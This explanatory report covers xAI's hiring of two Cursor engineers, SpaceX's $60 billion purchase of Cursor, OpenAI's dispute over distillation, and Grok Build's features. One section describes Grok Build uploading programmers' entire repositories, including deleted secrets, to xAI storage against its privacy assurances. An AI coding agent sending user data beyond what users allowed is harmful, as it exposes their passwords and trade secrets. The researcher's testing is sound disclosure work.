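xAI was the fourth company at which Milich and Ginsberg worked together. FinTech Weekly's *The Two Engineers Who Scaled Cursor to $2 Billion* traces their careers back to Skiff, a company they co-founded to make private, encrypted tools for documents and email. Ginsberg was its chief technology officer. Skiff had 2.5 million users when Notion, which makes a popular app for notes and shared documents, bought it. Milich then led Notion's email product. In June 2025 both moved to Cursor, where they shared the title "Head of Engineering, Product". They had therefore worked on tools for programmers for only about nine months when xAI hired them.

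Milich and Ginsberg did not found Cursor or build its original editor, so FinTech Weekly is too generous in calling them "the two people most responsible" for its product. Cursor reached $100 million in revenue with a team of 30, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies. Its annualised revenue had already grown to $500 million by May 2025, the month before they joined.

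It then quadrupled to $2 billion while they were there. They deserve some of the credit, but Anthropic had released much stronger models just before they started, and Cursor released its own model, Composer, a few months later. Business Today's *Amid xAI co-founder exits, Elon Musk poaches key engineers* (2026), on the other hand, slightly understates their role by describing them as part of the product engineering team, which they led.

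### What product engineers can improve

Product engineers build the parts of a coding agent that surround the model, including the harness and the screens where a programmer reads the agent's work. Ginsberg's Debug Mode is an example. He built it over the Thanksgiving holiday because he wanted to use it himself, according to FinTech Weekly, and Cursor released it a few weeks later.

In Debug Mode, the agent first adds temporary lines of code that record what the program does as it runs. It then asks the user to trigger the bug and reads the record before proposing a fix. Without this record, the same model may read the code, guess at the cause and start editing. If a shop's website sometimes charges customers twice, for example, the code may look correct, but the record could show that a single click sends two payment requests.

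Choosing what the model reads is a large part of the work. A big project can have thousands of files, far more than fit in a context window, and irrelevant text costs money and can distract the model. Cursor's staff discussed one way to handle this, subagents, on the podcast Latent Space. A subagent is a second agent that the main agent gives a task. It might read thirty files to find out where a program checks passwords, then report back in a paragraph. Only that paragraph is added to the main agent's conversation.

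Small choices in tool design also matter. If an agent can edit a file only by rewriting all of it, the model must reproduce a 2,000-line file to correct one line, and it may change others by accident. A tool that replaces one passage with another is faster and safer, but it fails if the model gets the original wording wrong. An engineer can make the tool return the closest matching lines with the error, so that the model can correct the wording and try again.

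The programmer also needs help checking what the agent has done. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*, an interview from 2024, one of Cursor's developers said that a wrong suggestion from GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion tool, was only a little annoying, because the programmer could type another character and perhaps get a better one. An agent may change twenty files before anyone looks, and a mistake in one of them is easy to miss. FinTech Weekly notes reports from the week of the hires that Amazon had called a mandatory meeting about outages linked to AI-assisted code changes. Cursor's cloud agents test their changes and can show the programmer a video of the result, which is quicker to check than a long list of edits.

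Product engineers can make an agent faster without retraining a model, for instance by sending easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. They can also learn from what users do. If programmers keep undoing an agent's changes to one kind of file, the team can rewrite the agent's instructions and check whether programmers undo fewer changes. But learning this way requires many users, which Cursor had and xAI did not.

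Milich and Ginsberg would also have to work differently at xAI. Cursor released updates every two weeks, and Ginsberg argued publicly for letting engineers take a feature from idea to release themselves. At xAI, many decisions about features went through the group chat that a former employee had described to Field. Reporting directly to Musk could get Milich and Ginsberg quick answers, but it would not give their engineers the same freedom.

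### What they could not fix

Good product work can get more out of a weak model, up to a point. For example, a product can run several agents on the same task and keep the best result. If a model completes a task 40% of the time and its failures are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 78% of the time. But failures are often related. A model that misunderstands how a database works will probably misunderstand it in all three attempts. Something also has to recognise the right answer. Anthropic and OpenAI can use the same technique with stronger models.

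Cursor had not built a base model from scratch either. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* explains that the company took an open-source model and trained it further for software engineering, including with reinforcement learning. Federico Cassano, who explained the method for Cursor, did not move to xAI with Milich and Ginsberg. The two knew how to turn a model into a product that programmers liked, but little in their careers suggests that they had trained a model themselves.

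Milich and Ginsberg were better placed to address the shortage of feedback than the other reported causes of Grok's lag. Engineers at Musk's companies preferred other tools. A better agent could win some of them back, and xAI could then work on their complaints, but it could not win back many if they had left because of the model itself.

They could do less about the design of Grok Code Fast 1, although a harness that split long jobs into small tasks might have helped. It could also have passed the hardest steps to a larger model, once xAI had one that was good at coding.

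Fixing poor training data was mostly outside Milich and Ginsberg's field. A product team can record which edits users keep or undo, and a lab can train on those records if users allow it. But Cursor's records stayed at Cursor, and xAI could not collect its own until it released an agent.

Within seven weeks of the hires, SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor and an option to buy the company, so Musk evidently did not think that hiring the two managers was enough. Martin Peers of The Information wrote that Musk would consider the purchase mainly because xAI could not catch up in coding on its own. That was a columnist's judgement, and a few weeks was too short to tell whether the new managers were succeeding.

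### Going back to rejected applicants

In March, Musk was trying to hire many more people from what Quiroz-Gutierrez calls an extremely limited pool of AI specialists. In his apology on X, Musk acknowledged that xAI had turned down many talented people, some without "even an interview". He added that he and Baris Akis, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Human Capital, were "going through the company interview history" and contacting promising candidates again.

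Akis may also have helped recruit Milich and Ginsberg. On the day of their announcements, Musk thanked Akis for helping to build xAI, in a reply that also tagged the two engineers. Musk wrote that if he could go back in time, "you would be on the founding team". The exchange suggests that Akis's role in xAI's hiring went beyond reading old interview notes, though it does not show what he did.

Returning to rejected applicants is quick because the company has already met many of them and knows roughly what they can do. But the best ones have probably found good jobs since, and Babu reported that xAI had to improve its terms for some of them. The number who accepted is not public.

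xAI was also recruiting across its teams and for the joint project with Tesla, according to Business Today. One arrival that month had the experience in model training that the two product leaders lacked. Devendra Chaplot, a former researcher at Facebook, came from Thinking Machines Lab, which was itself hiring people away from xAI. No public report names anyone else who moved from Cursor to xAI before the April partnership. By April xAI had cut several members of its own recruiting team, an odd thing to do in the middle of a hiring drive unless Musk and Akis were handling much of it themselves.

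### Their jobs since March

In an April memo assigning leadership roles, Michael Nicolls, xAI's new president, told staff that the lab was "clearly behind" its competitors. According to Business Insider, which saw the memo, he put Milich and Ginsberg in charge of the product team, which was to oversee Grok Main, Grok Voice and Grok Imagine.

Grok Code is missing from that list, which is surprising, since xAI had hired the pair to help it catch up in coding. Hwang had reported in March that they would work on Grok Code Fast 1. The memo gave the problems that product engineers could not solve to other people. Beibin Li, a former researcher at Microsoft and Meta, got post-training for Grok Code, the stage that adapts a base model to particular kinds of work. Chaplot took charge of pretraining, and Matt Monson, who directed software for Starlink, took charge of data.

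Milich and Ginsberg may also have worked on the coding agent, Grok Build, which came out about a month after the memo. The product team was a natural place to design it, but no public account establishes who led that work or how much the two contributed.

Milich and Ginsberg may no longer report directly to Musk. Wayt listed Nicolls as in charge of xAI by May 7, and it is not public whether the two now report to him. The April memo is the last public account of their jobs, and there are no reports that either has left. Reporting directly to Musk was also less exclusive than it sounded, because he had at times managed dozens of people directly.

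Weeks after SpaceX obtained its option to buy Cursor, The Information reported that Cursor employees had been visiting xAI's offices to meet staff and discuss their work. More people then left xAI, some in another round of cuts. SpaceX completed the purchase in August, as Cursor (2026) announced on its blog, putting Milich and Ginsberg in the same group as the company they had left. On the day SpaceX announced the deal was complete, Musk told Cursor's staff by video that his AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he was not used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

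## SpaceX's purchase of Cursor and the dispute over OpenAI's models

On April 21, 2026, less than six weeks after xAI hired Milich and Ginsberg from Cursor, SpaceX announced an agreement with Cursor in a post on X. SpaceX could buy the company later in the year for $60 billion, or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) quotes the stated aim as creating "the world's best coding and knowledge work AI".

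The post was 72 words long. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), a sceptical note from a firm that researches private companies, points out that the post did not mention whether the agreement was binding or whether other bidders could still come forward. SpaceX's prospectus for its stock market listing gave more detail in May. *A single new sentence in SpaceX's amended IPO filing* (Tully, 2026) describes the $10 billion as breakup and service fees that SpaceX would owe if it cancelled. Fortune (2026) puts the termination fee at $1.5 billion, so the other $8.5 billion was presumably for the joint work.

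The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz called the arrangement a call option, which is a right, but not an obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. The buyer of an ordinary option pays for it upfront and does not get the money back, whereas SpaceX would owe the $10 billion only if it decided against buying Cursor. Buying Cursor would cost $60 billion, which was $50 billion more than declining. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor had been in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion. If that valuation was about right, SpaceX had little to lose by going ahead, and Tully considered the purchase highly likely for much the same reason.

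SpaceX had filed confidentially to go public shortly before the announcement. Buying Cursor outright in April would probably have complicated that filing, because SpaceX would have had to include a large new business in it. An option let the companies start working together immediately and delay the purchase until SpaceX had publicly traded shares to pay with.

### What each company lacked

Few programmers used SpaceX's models. Bloomberg reported that xAI had spent months trying to persuade businesses to use Grok for coding. Tunguz calculated that by April the weekly volume of work going through xAI's models had fallen 90% from its peak, and that Anthropic was handling more than 100 times as much. Cursor had more than a million daily users, according to PitchBook. Tunguz said SpaceX was buying an option on "the distribution it couldn't retain".

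Cursor lacked computing power and a strong base model of its own, and it bought much of what it sold from its competitors. The American Bazaar mentions a report from the week before the announcement that xAI would rent computing power in its data centres to Cursor, so the option extended an existing relationship. PitchBook correctly guessed that the joint work would be training a coding model on xAI's computers.

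The terms protected Cursor well if SpaceX changed its mind. According to Fortune's account of the prospectus, Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of its financial year. The $10 billion it would have received was almost four times that amount and five times what it had been trying to raise. The money would have paid for a lot of model training, and Cursor would not have had to sell any shares to get it.

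Being associated with one lab was a risk for Cursor. Its customers could choose among models from several suppliers, and those suppliers now had reason to expect Musk would soon own the company.

### Lawyers limit contact between the staffs

In the third week of May, xAI's general counsel, James Burnham, sent employees guidelines on dealing with people from Cursor. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said the guidelines limited contact to what the technical partnership required.

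The most likely reason is competition law. In the United States, companies that plan a large merger must generally keep operating independently until they complete it. Regulators can fine them for coordinating early, which lawyers call "gun-jumping". xAI and Cursor had also become more direct competitors on May 14, when xAI released its own coding agent, Grok Build. If an xAI manager had learned Cursor's planned autumn prices, xAI could have set its own prices in response, and it would still have had that information if the purchase fell through.

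Burnham's guidelines let engineers from the two companies train a model together, but made it harder for the companies to combine their products, plan prices or share what they knew about customers. SpaceX completed the purchase 115 days after the April announcement, six weeks after Musk's mid-year deadline. Cursor's million users could therefore do little to help him meet it, and the most that xAI could get from Cursor in time was help with training.

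### From the listing to completion

SpaceX sold shares to investors at $135 each, and they began trading on June 12. The sale raised about $85.7 billion before costs, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). SpaceX received the last of that money on June 15 and announced the next day that it would buy Cursor entirely with stock, although it could have paid in cash. *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the shares were by then trading above $200, which valued SpaceX at $2.64 trillion.

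The agreement fixed the price at $60 billion, to be paid in SpaceX shares. The number of shares would depend on their average price over the seven trading days before completion. At $200 a share, for example, SpaceX would need to issue 300 million. The fixed price protected Cursor's owners if SpaceX's shares fell during the summer, but SpaceX would then have to issue more shares, diluting its existing shareholders.

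SpaceX's shares had fallen by the time the purchase went through on August 14, when the company issued 389,289,254 shares. Dividing $60 billion by that number gives a price of about $154 a share, so SpaceX issued roughly 30% more shares than it would have needed at $200.

The $154 figure is hard to reconcile with other reports of the share price. Fortune (2026) wrote in early August that the stock had fallen roughly 50% from its peak of $211, which would put it near $105. It also reported a further 7% drop in after-hours trading following the company's results. For the average over the next seven trading days to reach $154, the shares would have had to rise quickly by almost half. Fortune's percentage may be wrong. If it was right and the shares did not recover, Cursor's owners received stock worth about $41 billion.

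Existing shareholders gave up a small part of the company either way. Based on its market value and share price, SpaceX had about 13 billion shares in June, and the new shares added about 3%. Tully had predicted 3.5%. Cursor's four founders had each kept 4.5% of their company, a stake worth $2.7 billion at the agreed price.

Cursor became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX. MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* reports that Cursor expected to develop and run more powerful models on SpaceX's computers. Cursor described those computers as the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI.

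### Was Cursor worth $60 billion?

SpaceX's price was 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue in April, which was $2 billion. By May that revenue had reached $3 billion, so the same price was 20 times revenue. The ratio had been higher than in May the previous November, when investors valued Cursor at $29.3 billion and its annualised revenue had just passed $1 billion. SpaceX's price was about twice that valuation, and Cursor's revenue had nearly tripled by May.

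SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus from June, shows that its AI division, which includes the social network X, took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, or about $3.3 billion a year at that rate. The purchase of Cursor nearly doubled that revenue. The division had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the same quarter and spent $7.7 billion on equipment and buildings. That capital spending would not necessarily bring in programmers, and at the same rate it would pass $60 billion in about two years.

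Cursor was probably worth more to SpaceX than to most other buyers. It could supply the outside users that xAI lacked, and xAI had the computers to train the next version of its models. Cursor had taken about three years to build an editor that a million people use every day. xAI might have done it faster, but its rivals would have kept improving their products in the meantime.

Paying in stock made the purchase cheaper than it looks if SpaceX's shares were overpriced. The market valued SpaceX at $2.64 trillion, about 141 times its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. SpaceX was exchanging shares at that price for Cursor, which cost 20 times Cursor's own revenue. Tully warned that SpaceX intended to spend "what could be vastly overvalued shares" on expensive companies whose value depended on hopes of future growth. But the relative price matters most to a SpaceX shareholder, because the exchange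 would be just as fair if both companies were worth half their stated value.

The first argument against the price is Cursor's costs, because revenue is a poor guide to the value of a company that pays much of it to its suppliers. If Cursor kept 20 cents of each dollar after paying for models and computing, its $3 billion in revenue would leave $600 million, and SpaceX would have paid 100 times that amount. If it kept 70 cents, as a conventional software company might, it would have $2.1 billion left, and the price would be less than 29 times that. Cursor's profits were not public, but its backer's complaint to Garfinkle suggests that the margin was thin.

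SpaceX could improve those margins by moving Cursor's users from Claude and OpenAI's models to its own. Lost rental income would reduce the saving, because SpaceX cannot rent out the chips it uses to answer Cursor users' requests. Anthropic was renting some of the same capacity.

Cursor could also lose revenue easily, since many programmers already used rival tools alongside it. PitchBook doubted the whole line of reasoning. It described part of SpaceX's valuation as "narrative premium", based mainly on the story around xAI, and saw the purchase as another reason to question that premium. Fortune also cited Garfinkle's earlier finding that investors disagreed about Cursor's future. Some thought it had to go public, which would require much better finances, while others expected a large company to buy it.

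The multiple of revenue was not unusual for Cursor, and the argument about overvalued shares partly favours SpaceX. The objection about margins is harder to answer. SpaceX had paid $60 billion for a popular editor that would keep earning little on each customer unless SpaceX could offer a model that users would choose over Claude. If it could, the purchase had a reasonable chance of being worth the price.

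### When a supplier's rival buys the customer

Cursor had always competed with some of its suppliers, because Anthropic and OpenAI also sold coding agents. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor created another conflict. When a programmer using Cursor asked an OpenAI model to fix a bug, the request and the reply passed through Cursor's systems. After August 14, those systems belonged to SpaceX, which also made Grok, a competing model.

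The replies were valuable to anyone training a coding model. A long session records the programmer's request, the files the agent opened, the changes it tried, the test results and the final fix, which is the kind of data xAI had been short of. A lab that collected thousands of such sessions could use them for distillation. IDC, a market research firm, argues in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that products like Cursor increase this risk because they generate so much of this output in an orderly form. IDC adds that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

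A lab can try to guard against this with a change-of-control clause, which lets one party end the contract if another company buys the other party. Without one, the lab may have to keep serving a customer that a rival has bought.

Suppliers had already cut off customers for similar reasons. When OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf, another AI code editor, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude, and it later did the same to xAI's own developers. SpaceX therefore had good reason to think that at least one of Cursor's suppliers might object to the purchase.

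### OpenAI's notice of August 28

On August 28, two weeks after the purchase went through, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it had told SpaceX it would end its contract with Cursor, and proposed to shut off its models on November 12. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and OpenAI described November 12 as the latest date it could offer. That is exactly 90 days after the sale on August 14, which suggests that the contract set a 90-day limit.

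Until then, Cursor's users could keep using the OpenAI models they already had, but Cursor would not get new ones, including Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI wrote that Astra's abilities gave the company "a new level of accountability" for how customers used the model.

OpenAI explained that it "cannot be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms" because of its experience with Musk's other companies. It accused Twitter, now X, of breaking a contract with it after Musk bought the network in 2022, and said that Twitter had broken many other companies' contracts as well.

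The other was xAI. Musk had testified under oath in the spring that xAI distilled OpenAI's models, according to an April 30 Forbes report linked in OpenAI's statement. IDC also says Musk acknowledged that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to do this, and OpenAI noted that xAI's terms are similar. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for $150 billion, claiming that it had abandoned its mission as a non-profit. A jury rejected the case in May because he had filed it too late.

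The testimony supports OpenAI's decision better than the Twitter dispute does. Twitter's breach was several years old, and a social network had little use for a coding model's outputs. Musk's admission was about distillation, the practice OpenAI feared, at the lab that would now share an owner with Cursor. It did not show that anyone planned to use Cursor for this. But a supplier cannot take back outputs once they have been used to train a model, so OpenAI had reason to act before there was proof.

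OpenAI could also gain commercially from the decision. Its own coding agent, Codex, was competing with Cursor, and IDC argued that programmers who wanted OpenAI's best models in a harness designed for those models would have one more reason to choose Codex. OpenAI would lose Cursor's payments for its models, but some Cursor users would move to Codex or pay OpenAI directly.

IDC points out that programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software send requests to a model and identifies the account to bill. Cursor normally handles access and billing, and lets users switch between models from a menu. Programmers using their own keys would have needed separate OpenAI accounts and lost some of that convenience.

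If OpenAI had mainly wanted to move programmers to Codex, it would have had little reason to make an exception that let them stay in Cursor. If it had feared any output passing through Cursor's software, it would also have hesitated, since the replies would still appear there. With individual accounts, as IDC notes, OpenAI would have a contract with each customer and could more easily see who was responsible for unusual use. This advantage fits the reason OpenAI gave, although the benefit to Codex may have made the decision easier.

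### Musk, Cursor and Anthropic respond

Musk replied on X early the next morning that he "couldn't care less". He called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, untrustworthy and repeated his claim that they had stolen a non-profit. Shah and Kalia, in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, also report a more conciliatory answer from Michael Truell, the Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, who said his company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. According to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*, he added that Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years.

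Cursor also played down the damage, saying that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its users. If that applied to the million daily users whom PitchBook counted in April, the cutoff would have affected about 50,000 people a day. Cursor had an interest in making the number sound small. The figure also covered only the models that OpenAI had already released, and Astra could have attracted many more users. Businesses that bought Cursor for its choice of models might have minded the loss even if their programmers seldom used OpenAI's.

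Cursor had alternatives to OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with xAI. IDC thought the next version, Grok 4.6, was better at coding than its reputation suggested and had gained real use inside Cursor, but still expected the loss of OpenAI's models to weaken Cursor and make it more dependent on Anthropic.

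Anthropic took the opposite course to OpenAI. Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to add computing power to support Claude in Cursor. This is surprising at first, because Anthropic had acted against Windsurf in a similar situation and had at least as much reason as OpenAI to worry about SpaceX, since xAI had reportedly distilled Claude too.

IDC's explanation is that Anthropic needed SpaceX's computers. The VC Corner's *SpaceX Just Filed the Biggest IPO in History* notes that either company could end the rental agreement on 90 days' notice. A quarrel over Cursor could have put that capacity at risk, although SpaceX would also have lost a very large customer. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (Manuel, 2026) quotes a passage of the prospectus showing that the agreement covers Colossus II as well as the original Colossus. Musk had expected in February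 that Colossus II would help Grok overtake Claude, but by the summer SpaceX was renting part of it to Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Anthropic also had a business reason to stay. Crowdfund Insider describes Cursor as one of the largest buyers of other companies' models, and OpenAI's departure would have left more of that business for Claude. Brown's promise was good news for Cursor's users, but Cursor now relied heavily on Anthropic, a competitor whose goodwill probably depended on its separate contract with SpaceX.

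### The agreement of December 2

On November 12, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it. On December 2, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the editor Grok Build. The editor's X account published the news a few minutes before OpenAI did.

The editor would keep its access to OpenAI's models and offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Sol 6.2 and Astra, the model OpenAI had planned to withhold. In return, OpenAI obtained stronger protections on how customers could use its models and their outputs, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which carries Reuters' report. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI said it was also improving its own safeguards.

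*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as crediting "important technical progress" by the two companies' teams. The wording suggests that the companies changed their systems as well as the contract. By Musk's own account, xAI had already broken a rule against training on OpenAI's outputs, so a written promise not to do so would have added little by itself. Technical limits on who can store or read the outputs would make a breach harder to commit and easier to detect.

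The outcome fits OpenAI's original explanation fairly well, since OpenAI had objected to the risk of misuse and returned when it had better protection. OpenAI may also have used the threat of a cutoff to get a better contract, which is compatible with that explanation and can't be ruled out because the price is undisclosed. SpaceX evidently cared more about access than Musk had suggested, because its engineers spent part of the autumn working with OpenAI's to keep the models available.

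## Grok Build: how xAI's coding agent works

Until November 30, 2026, the name Grok Build referred only to xAI's terminal tool, which the lab released as an early beta on May 14. A programmer installs it with one command, opens a project folder and types "grok". SpaceXSI's *Getting Started* suggests "Explain this repo" as a first request, because it works on any codebase and changes nothing. Scripts can also start the agent without its text interface, for example to run a check every night.

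### One task from plan to review

xAI's *Plan and implement code changes* takes a website's login system as its example. The site uses session cookies to remember who has logged in. Its server keeps a list of current visitors, and each visitor's browser holds a small piece of data that points to one entry in the list. The programmer asks Grok Build to replace the cookies with JWTs, signed digital passes that carry the visitor's identity, so that the server can check a signature instead of consulting a list. The old system has to keep working while the site changes over.

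In plan mode, the agent explores the codebase and writes a plan before it edits anything. This is useful when a careless edit could do serious harm, such as locking every customer out. The programmer turns it on by typing "/plan" or pressing Shift+Tab, and the agent can also enter it on its own when a task seems ambiguous. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends it for unclear requirements and large restructurings, but not for renaming things or fixing obvious bugs.

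For the login change, the agent would look for the code that creates the cookies and every page that checks them. It might then propose to issue the new passes, make each page accept either kind of login, and remove the cookies a week later. Grok Build then opens the plan for review. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* says the programmer can approve it, comment on individual steps or rewrite it. A programmer who knows that some customers visit only once a month could comment on the last step and ask for the cookies to stay for 60 days. This takes one sentence at the planning stage, but could mean changing many files again once the agent has edited the code.

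In plan mode, the agent can edit only the file that contains the plan until the programmer approves the plan. xAI's *Modes and Commands* specifies that this limit applies regardless of the permission settings, which control when the agent must ask before it acts. In auto mode, a classifier sorts actions into safe and dangerous and approves the safe ones. In always-approve mode, the agent acts without asking. Even in always-approve mode, therefore, the programmer can read the plan before the agent changes any code. Brethof AI's *Grok Build review*, a hands-on test from October, confirms that plan mode blocks the editing tools. The reviewer also liked the multiple-choice questions that the agent can ask while planning.

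After approval, the agent can divide the work among up to eight subagents at a time. Each has its own context window, according to xAI's product page, *Grok Build*. In xAI's login example, subagents handle research, tests and review in parallel. In another xAI demonstration, six subagents investigate why an online shop has slowed down. One examines the checkout, another the pricing software, and so on.

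Agents that edit the same files at the same time can overwrite each other's work. Grok Build can avoid this by giving each subagent a worktree, a separate working copy that shares the project's version history. One subagent could then write tests for the new passes while another changed the login page. If both changed the same lines, someone would still have to reconcile the two versions, so worktrees suit tasks that can be split into independent parts.

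Grok Build shows each edit as a diff, which lists the lines the agent removed and added. The programmer can compare the diffs with the approved plan. If the plan was for every page to accept both kinds of login, but the diff for the checkout page shows that the agent deleted the cookie check, the mistake is fairly easy to spot.

### Features that Claude Code and Codex already had

Most of this was familiar to users of Claude Code, which had offered plan mode, subagents and a way to run from scripts since 2025. Codex also had planning and parallel agents by the spring of 2026. Grok Build's controls are very similar to Claude Code's. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes switching modes with Shift+Tab and an auto mode in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user.

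xAI made a selling point of the resemblance. Grok Build could read AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that Codex also uses, and connect to tools through MCP, a standard that Anthropic had introduced. A programmer could therefore try it on an existing project without writing new instructions or reconnecting every tool. This was a sensible approach for a latecomer, but it left programmers with few reasons to switch unless the model was better or cheaper. Commenting on individual steps of a plan was a useful refinement, and Brethof AI listed it among the tool's main strengths.

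### The first subscribers and the July uploads

The launch price kept most programmers out, because only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, xAI's most expensive plan, could use the beta. Ticong's *Elon Musk’s xAI Launches ‘Grok Build,’ a Coding Agent for Developers* puts the plan's price at $300 a month, while a set of personal notes, *Grok Build*, records an introductory price of $99. xAI opened the beta to subscribers of SuperGrok, which cost $30 a month, and X Premium Plus around May 25 (the date comes from ShareAllAI, a minor website). xAI needed outside users to find faults in the tool, so eleven days at the higher price probably did little harm.

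In July, one of those outsiders, a researcher who publishes as cereblab, discovered that Grok Build was sending programmers' entire projects to a storage area that xAI ran on Google's cloud. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* reproduces the evidence. The researcher put a file with a unique marker in a project, then told the agent to reply "OK" and not to read any files. Grok Build uploaded the whole project anyway. The researcher intercepted the upload and recovered the marked file, along with the project's full history of changes.

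Any coding agent has to send some code to its model, but Grok Build also uploaded far more data to xAI's storage. *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a test on a 12 GB project whose files the model never read. Grok Build sent about 192 KB to the model and 5.10 GiB to storage, roughly 28,000 times as much.

The project history made the leak worse because it keeps deleted material, such as a database password that a programmer saved in the code and removed the next day. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) says that programmers whose projects contained passwords or access keys might have to replace them. For a business, the code itself could also be a trade secret.

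xAI had told programmers that nothing from their codebases left their machines during a session. Researchers found that turning off a privacy setting called "Improve the model" did not stop the uploads. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, xAI replied that it had respected the choice of users who disabled data upload, and that during the early beta it had kept data by default unless a customer had a zero-retention agreement. The two sides may have been referring to different settings. Even so, someone who had turned off the first one could reasonably have believed that the code was staying put.

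xAI has not explained why it wanted whole projects. The storage area was called "grok-code-session-traces", which suggests that the lab was collecting records of coding sessions, and it was short of exactly that kind of data. No published evidence shows that it trained a model on the uploads.

xAI stopped keeping data by default on July 12. According to CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement*, cereblab reported the next day that xAI had turned off the uploads remotely by changing a setting. Musk promised that xAI would delete everything it had collected. On July 15, xAI published Grok Build's source code, more than a million lines, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. Willison presumed that xAI did this to win back users' trust. xAI presented the open code as a privacy measure alongside the deletion,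 which supports that reading.

Publishing the code let outsiders look for hidden uploads and build their own version without them. It could not show that xAI had deleted the uploaded data from its servers, and xAI gave programmers no way to check. xAI also did not say how many people the uploads had affected. In October, Brethof AI found that telemetry, the automatic reporting of data to the developer, was off in the version it tested. It also found that the public code was a copy of a private original, that xAI updated the copy only every few weeks, and that xAI did not accept outside contributions. Most users install the ready-made program, so they still have to trust that it matches the public code.

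### The October bundle

On October 12, five months after launching Grok Build, xAI combined its chatbot, Cursor and paid membership of X in a single subscription (SpaceXSI, *Introducing The X Subscription*, 2026). Prices for individuals start at $8 a month, and a free plan includes a small allowance for the coding agents. The $30 Premium plan replaced three subscriptions that had cost $90 together.

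The more expensive plans give more usage per dollar. Ultra costs 25 times as much as the $8 plan and comes with 50 times the usage. But Brethof AI complains that xAI does not publish the basic allowance, so a customer cannot tell how many hours of coding either plan covers. Chat, images and video draw on the same allowance.

For Cursor's customers, the comparison depends on which plan they would otherwise have had. *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for software teams, lists the old plans beside their closest replacements. Prices are per month, and team prices are per person.

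| Old Cursor plan | Closest new plan |
|---|---|
| Hobby, free | Free |
| Pro, $20 | Premium, $30 |
| Pro+, $60 | Super, $100 |
| Ultra, $200 | Ultra, $200 |
| Teams Standard, $40 | Teams with a Premium seat, $30 |
| Teams Premium, $120 | Teams with a Super seat, $100 |

Teams pay less than before, and xAI promises at least twice as much coding with its own models as on the comparable Cursor plan. But Cursor's old paid plans included a monthly allowance for other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini. On the new plans, users pay the supplier's list price for these models from the first request, and the $8 plan does not offer them.

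A programmer who uses $20 worth of Claude a month, all of it covered by the old $20 Pro plan, would pay $50 on Premium, $30 for the plan and $20 for Claude. Someone who uses only Grok would pay $30 and get more coding than before. Business customers on the new plans also pay a surcharge of 25 cents per million tokens on many outside models, even if they use their own accounts with the supplier. Cornelißen calculates that a team using 400 million tokens a month would owe an extra $100. The surcharge also applies to cached tokens, which can make up much of an agent's usage.

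SpaceX had good reason to set prices this way, because Cursor's payments to its suppliers were the main weakness of the business it had bought. Existing customers could keep their old plans, but those who switched to the new terms could not go back.

### Cursor takes the Grok Build name

On November 30, the Cursor editor became the Grok Build desktop app, and the terminal tool became its companion. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the editor kept Cursor's logo. Existing agent sessions continued to work. The only urgent change was for teams that call the agent from other programs by writing "@Cursor" in a message. They have to write "@Build" from December 7.

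The larger change was inside the terminal tool, which began running on a further developed version of Cursor's agent harness. It looked the same but gained built-in support for models from Anthropic and Google, as well as several open ones, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Previously, users had to add outside models to a configuration file. OpenAI's models followed on December 2, when customers on the Premium, Teams and Enterprise plans could switch to them from a menu, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Build Adds OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Models to Terminal Coding Agent* (2026).

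xAI also made it easier to leave its rivals. A command called "/import-claude" copies a programmer's settings from Claude Code, and the terminal tool can pick up past sessions from both Claude Code and Codex. Cornelißen advises checking for passwords among the settings before importing them, and reviewing afterwards what the agent has permission to do.

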